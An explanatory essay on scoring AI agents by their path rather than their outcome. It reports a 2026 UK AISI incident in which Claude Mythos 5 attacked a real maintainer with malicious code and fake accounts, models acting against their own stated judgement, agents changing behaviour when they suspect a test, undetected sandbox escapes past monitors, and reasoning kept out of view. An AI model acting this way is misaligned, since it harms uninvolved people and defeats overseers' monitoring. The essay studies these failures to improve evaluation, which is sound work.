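If agent X took the stranger's seat in τ-bench, the scoring program would notice, because it compares the whole database with the key. Other detours leave no trace in the final records:

- **Looking at things.** Seven of the 13 airline tools and eight of the 15 shop tools only read data. An agent could use them to go through every customer's profile and still pass.
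- **Changing something and changing it back.** An agent might cancel a reservation to see what refund it would produce, then restore it. For those few minutes the seat was on sale.
- **Acting somewhere else.** An email to the wrong person, or a post on another website, isn't in the airline's database.
- **Skipping a step.** The agent may never have asked for the confirmation that the rules require.

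A better answer key would not help, because a good path and a bad one can produce the same final result. Yao and colleagues acknowledged this weakness but defended the check because it was fast and objective, and because agents already found it hard to pass. This defence was fair in 2024, when even the best agent failed most of the airline tasks. But this kind of check can miss a detour only in a run that passes, and the best agents now pass most of those tasks.

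### Scoring the path

To score the path, an evaluator needs the complete log and a way to test each rule against it. Some rules are easy to turn into code. To check that the agent opened only the customer's own records, a program can compare the customer number in every tool call with the one for that scenario. The confirmation rule takes more work:

1. Find every tool call that changed a record.
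2. Look back for the message in which the agent described that change.
3. Check that the user agreed after that message and before the call.
4. Mark a violation if either message is missing or describes a different change.

Code can handle the first step and the order of events, but a person or a language model has to decide whether "Oh, in that case just cancel it" counts as a yes.

The best-known measure of this kind is completion under policy, the share of runs in which the agent completes the task without breaking any applicable rule. It comes from *ST-WebAgentBench*, by Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, which tests agents that operate business websites. In the 2025 version, which has 222 tasks, three openly available agents had an average completion under policy of less than two-thirds of their ordinary completion rate. This means they broke at least one rule in more than a third of the tasks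 they completed, and a leaderboard of completion rates would count those tasks as successes.

Agent X's completion under policy is 90%. Another agent could also complete 90% of its tasks without breaking a rule, but break one in every task it fails, and so break rules twice as often as Agent X. Evaluations should therefore report the violation rate over all runs alongside completion under policy.

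A 2026 evaluation goes further and records how far along a harmful path each run got. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave eight models cybersecurity challenges in 100 simulated scenarios. Each challenge had a permitted target, and each run began with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The question was whether the model would attack outsiders instead. The researchers distinguished five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code to one:

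| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason when it stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
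| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons in the last column come from the models' written reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues call them indicative because many runs contained a mixture of reasons. They still help interpret the zeros, because a count of violations alone would treat GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 as equally safe. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it thought the attack wouldn't work, so its rate might rise if attacking became easier, while Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because the target was off limits.

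### The July 2026 incident

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built this evaluation after one of the Institute's own tests went wrong. In that test, held in July 2026, agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a software project run by a real person who had nothing to do with the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure that person into accepting the code.

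UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and reported that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

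The maintainer didn't accept the code, and the Institute found no evidence of real-world harm. The conditions were also unusual, because the Institute had deliberately switched on internet access and the safeguards that normally limit the model's use in cyberattacks were off. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the Institute accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

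The challenge measured success by whether the agent retrieved the data, which could not have revealed any of this. The Institute's security team found out because it noticed data leaving a test system, and only then went back through the runs.

### Was it an honest mistake?

Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas" and said they were part of the simulation. If it had good grounds for thinking so, the attack would look more like a factual mistake than a detour.

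Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the run in a simulation. They took the model's summary of its work from just before it submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person or that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when left to continue the task, it attacked in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. With an added section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

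Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument the model made, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. Honest errors should sometimes support the opposite conclusion, and they should shrink as the evidence improves. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task, though they admit that this is difficult to establish.

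Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even when they said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

These results don't give a rate for airline agents, because the experiments covered cybersecurity challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about other kinds of work. But the experiments show that an evaluator can't find out what an agent will do by asking it. An airline's agent may correctly explain that it must not touch other customers' bookings, but the airline still has to check whether it touches them when the flight is full.

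### Agents that suspect a test

A telephone system followed the same rules in the laboratory and on the public line. In Pittsburgh, callers behaved differently in the two settings, but the programs could not detect which setting they were in. An LLM agent may treat an oddly neat scenario or an implausible customer as a sign of a test and change its behavior.

This can distort the results in either direction. An agent that believes its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid in reality, so the test overestimates the danger. The test can also underestimate the danger, because an agent may hold back if it believes someone is examining its conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of both. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2%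 of runs, while the newer Claude models, which attacked far less, considered it much more often.

The newer models may therefore behave better, or may be better at recognising this kind of test. The Institute's researchers say they can't confidently separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the Institute and Anthropic disagree on this point.

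By December the problem had grown. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people oversee agents are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Institute's findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

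*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a measure Anthropic uses that is stricter than checking whether a model considers that it might be in a test. It draws on the model's internal activity as well as its words, and counts only transcripts in which awareness of a test appears to shape a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 met that threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

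If an agent takes fewer unsafe detours when it suspects a test, an evaluation can greatly understate how often it takes them in real use. Suppose a hypothetical agent takes a detour in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of the evaluator's runs, the measured rate is about 1.4%. If it suspects one in only 5% of conversations with real customers, the true rate is nearly 10%.

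If the evaluator looks only at runs where the agent shows no sign of suspecting a test, about 40 of the 1,000 runs remain. Even if none of those 40 contains a detour, the true detour rate could still be around 7%. The 40 runs may also come from unusual scenarios, and an agent can suspect a test without writing it down.

A more direct approach is to tell the agent that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that offered an obvious way to cheat and added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work, which was done in a couple of days, very tentative, and it used a single, rather blatant task.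 But an airline could easily run every scenario with and without such a sentence. A large difference would be a reason to distrust the low violation rate, since the agent might also have suspected a test in some of the runs without the sentence. A small difference would be weaker evidence for trusting the rate, because the sentence tells an agent that already suspects a test nothing new.

Scoring the path also requires a record of it, and the Institute's December figures are discouraging here too. In one experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitoring program checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped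 undetected in about 16% of all runs. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

Reading the agent's reasoning as well should help, but agents can now do more reasoning without writing it down. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

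An airline can enforce some rules without relying on any of this. After the July incident, the Institute concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves. If τ-bench's cancellation tool enforced the 24-hour limit and blocked the cancellation of other customers' reservations, those two detours would be impossible, even for an agent that knew nobody was watching.
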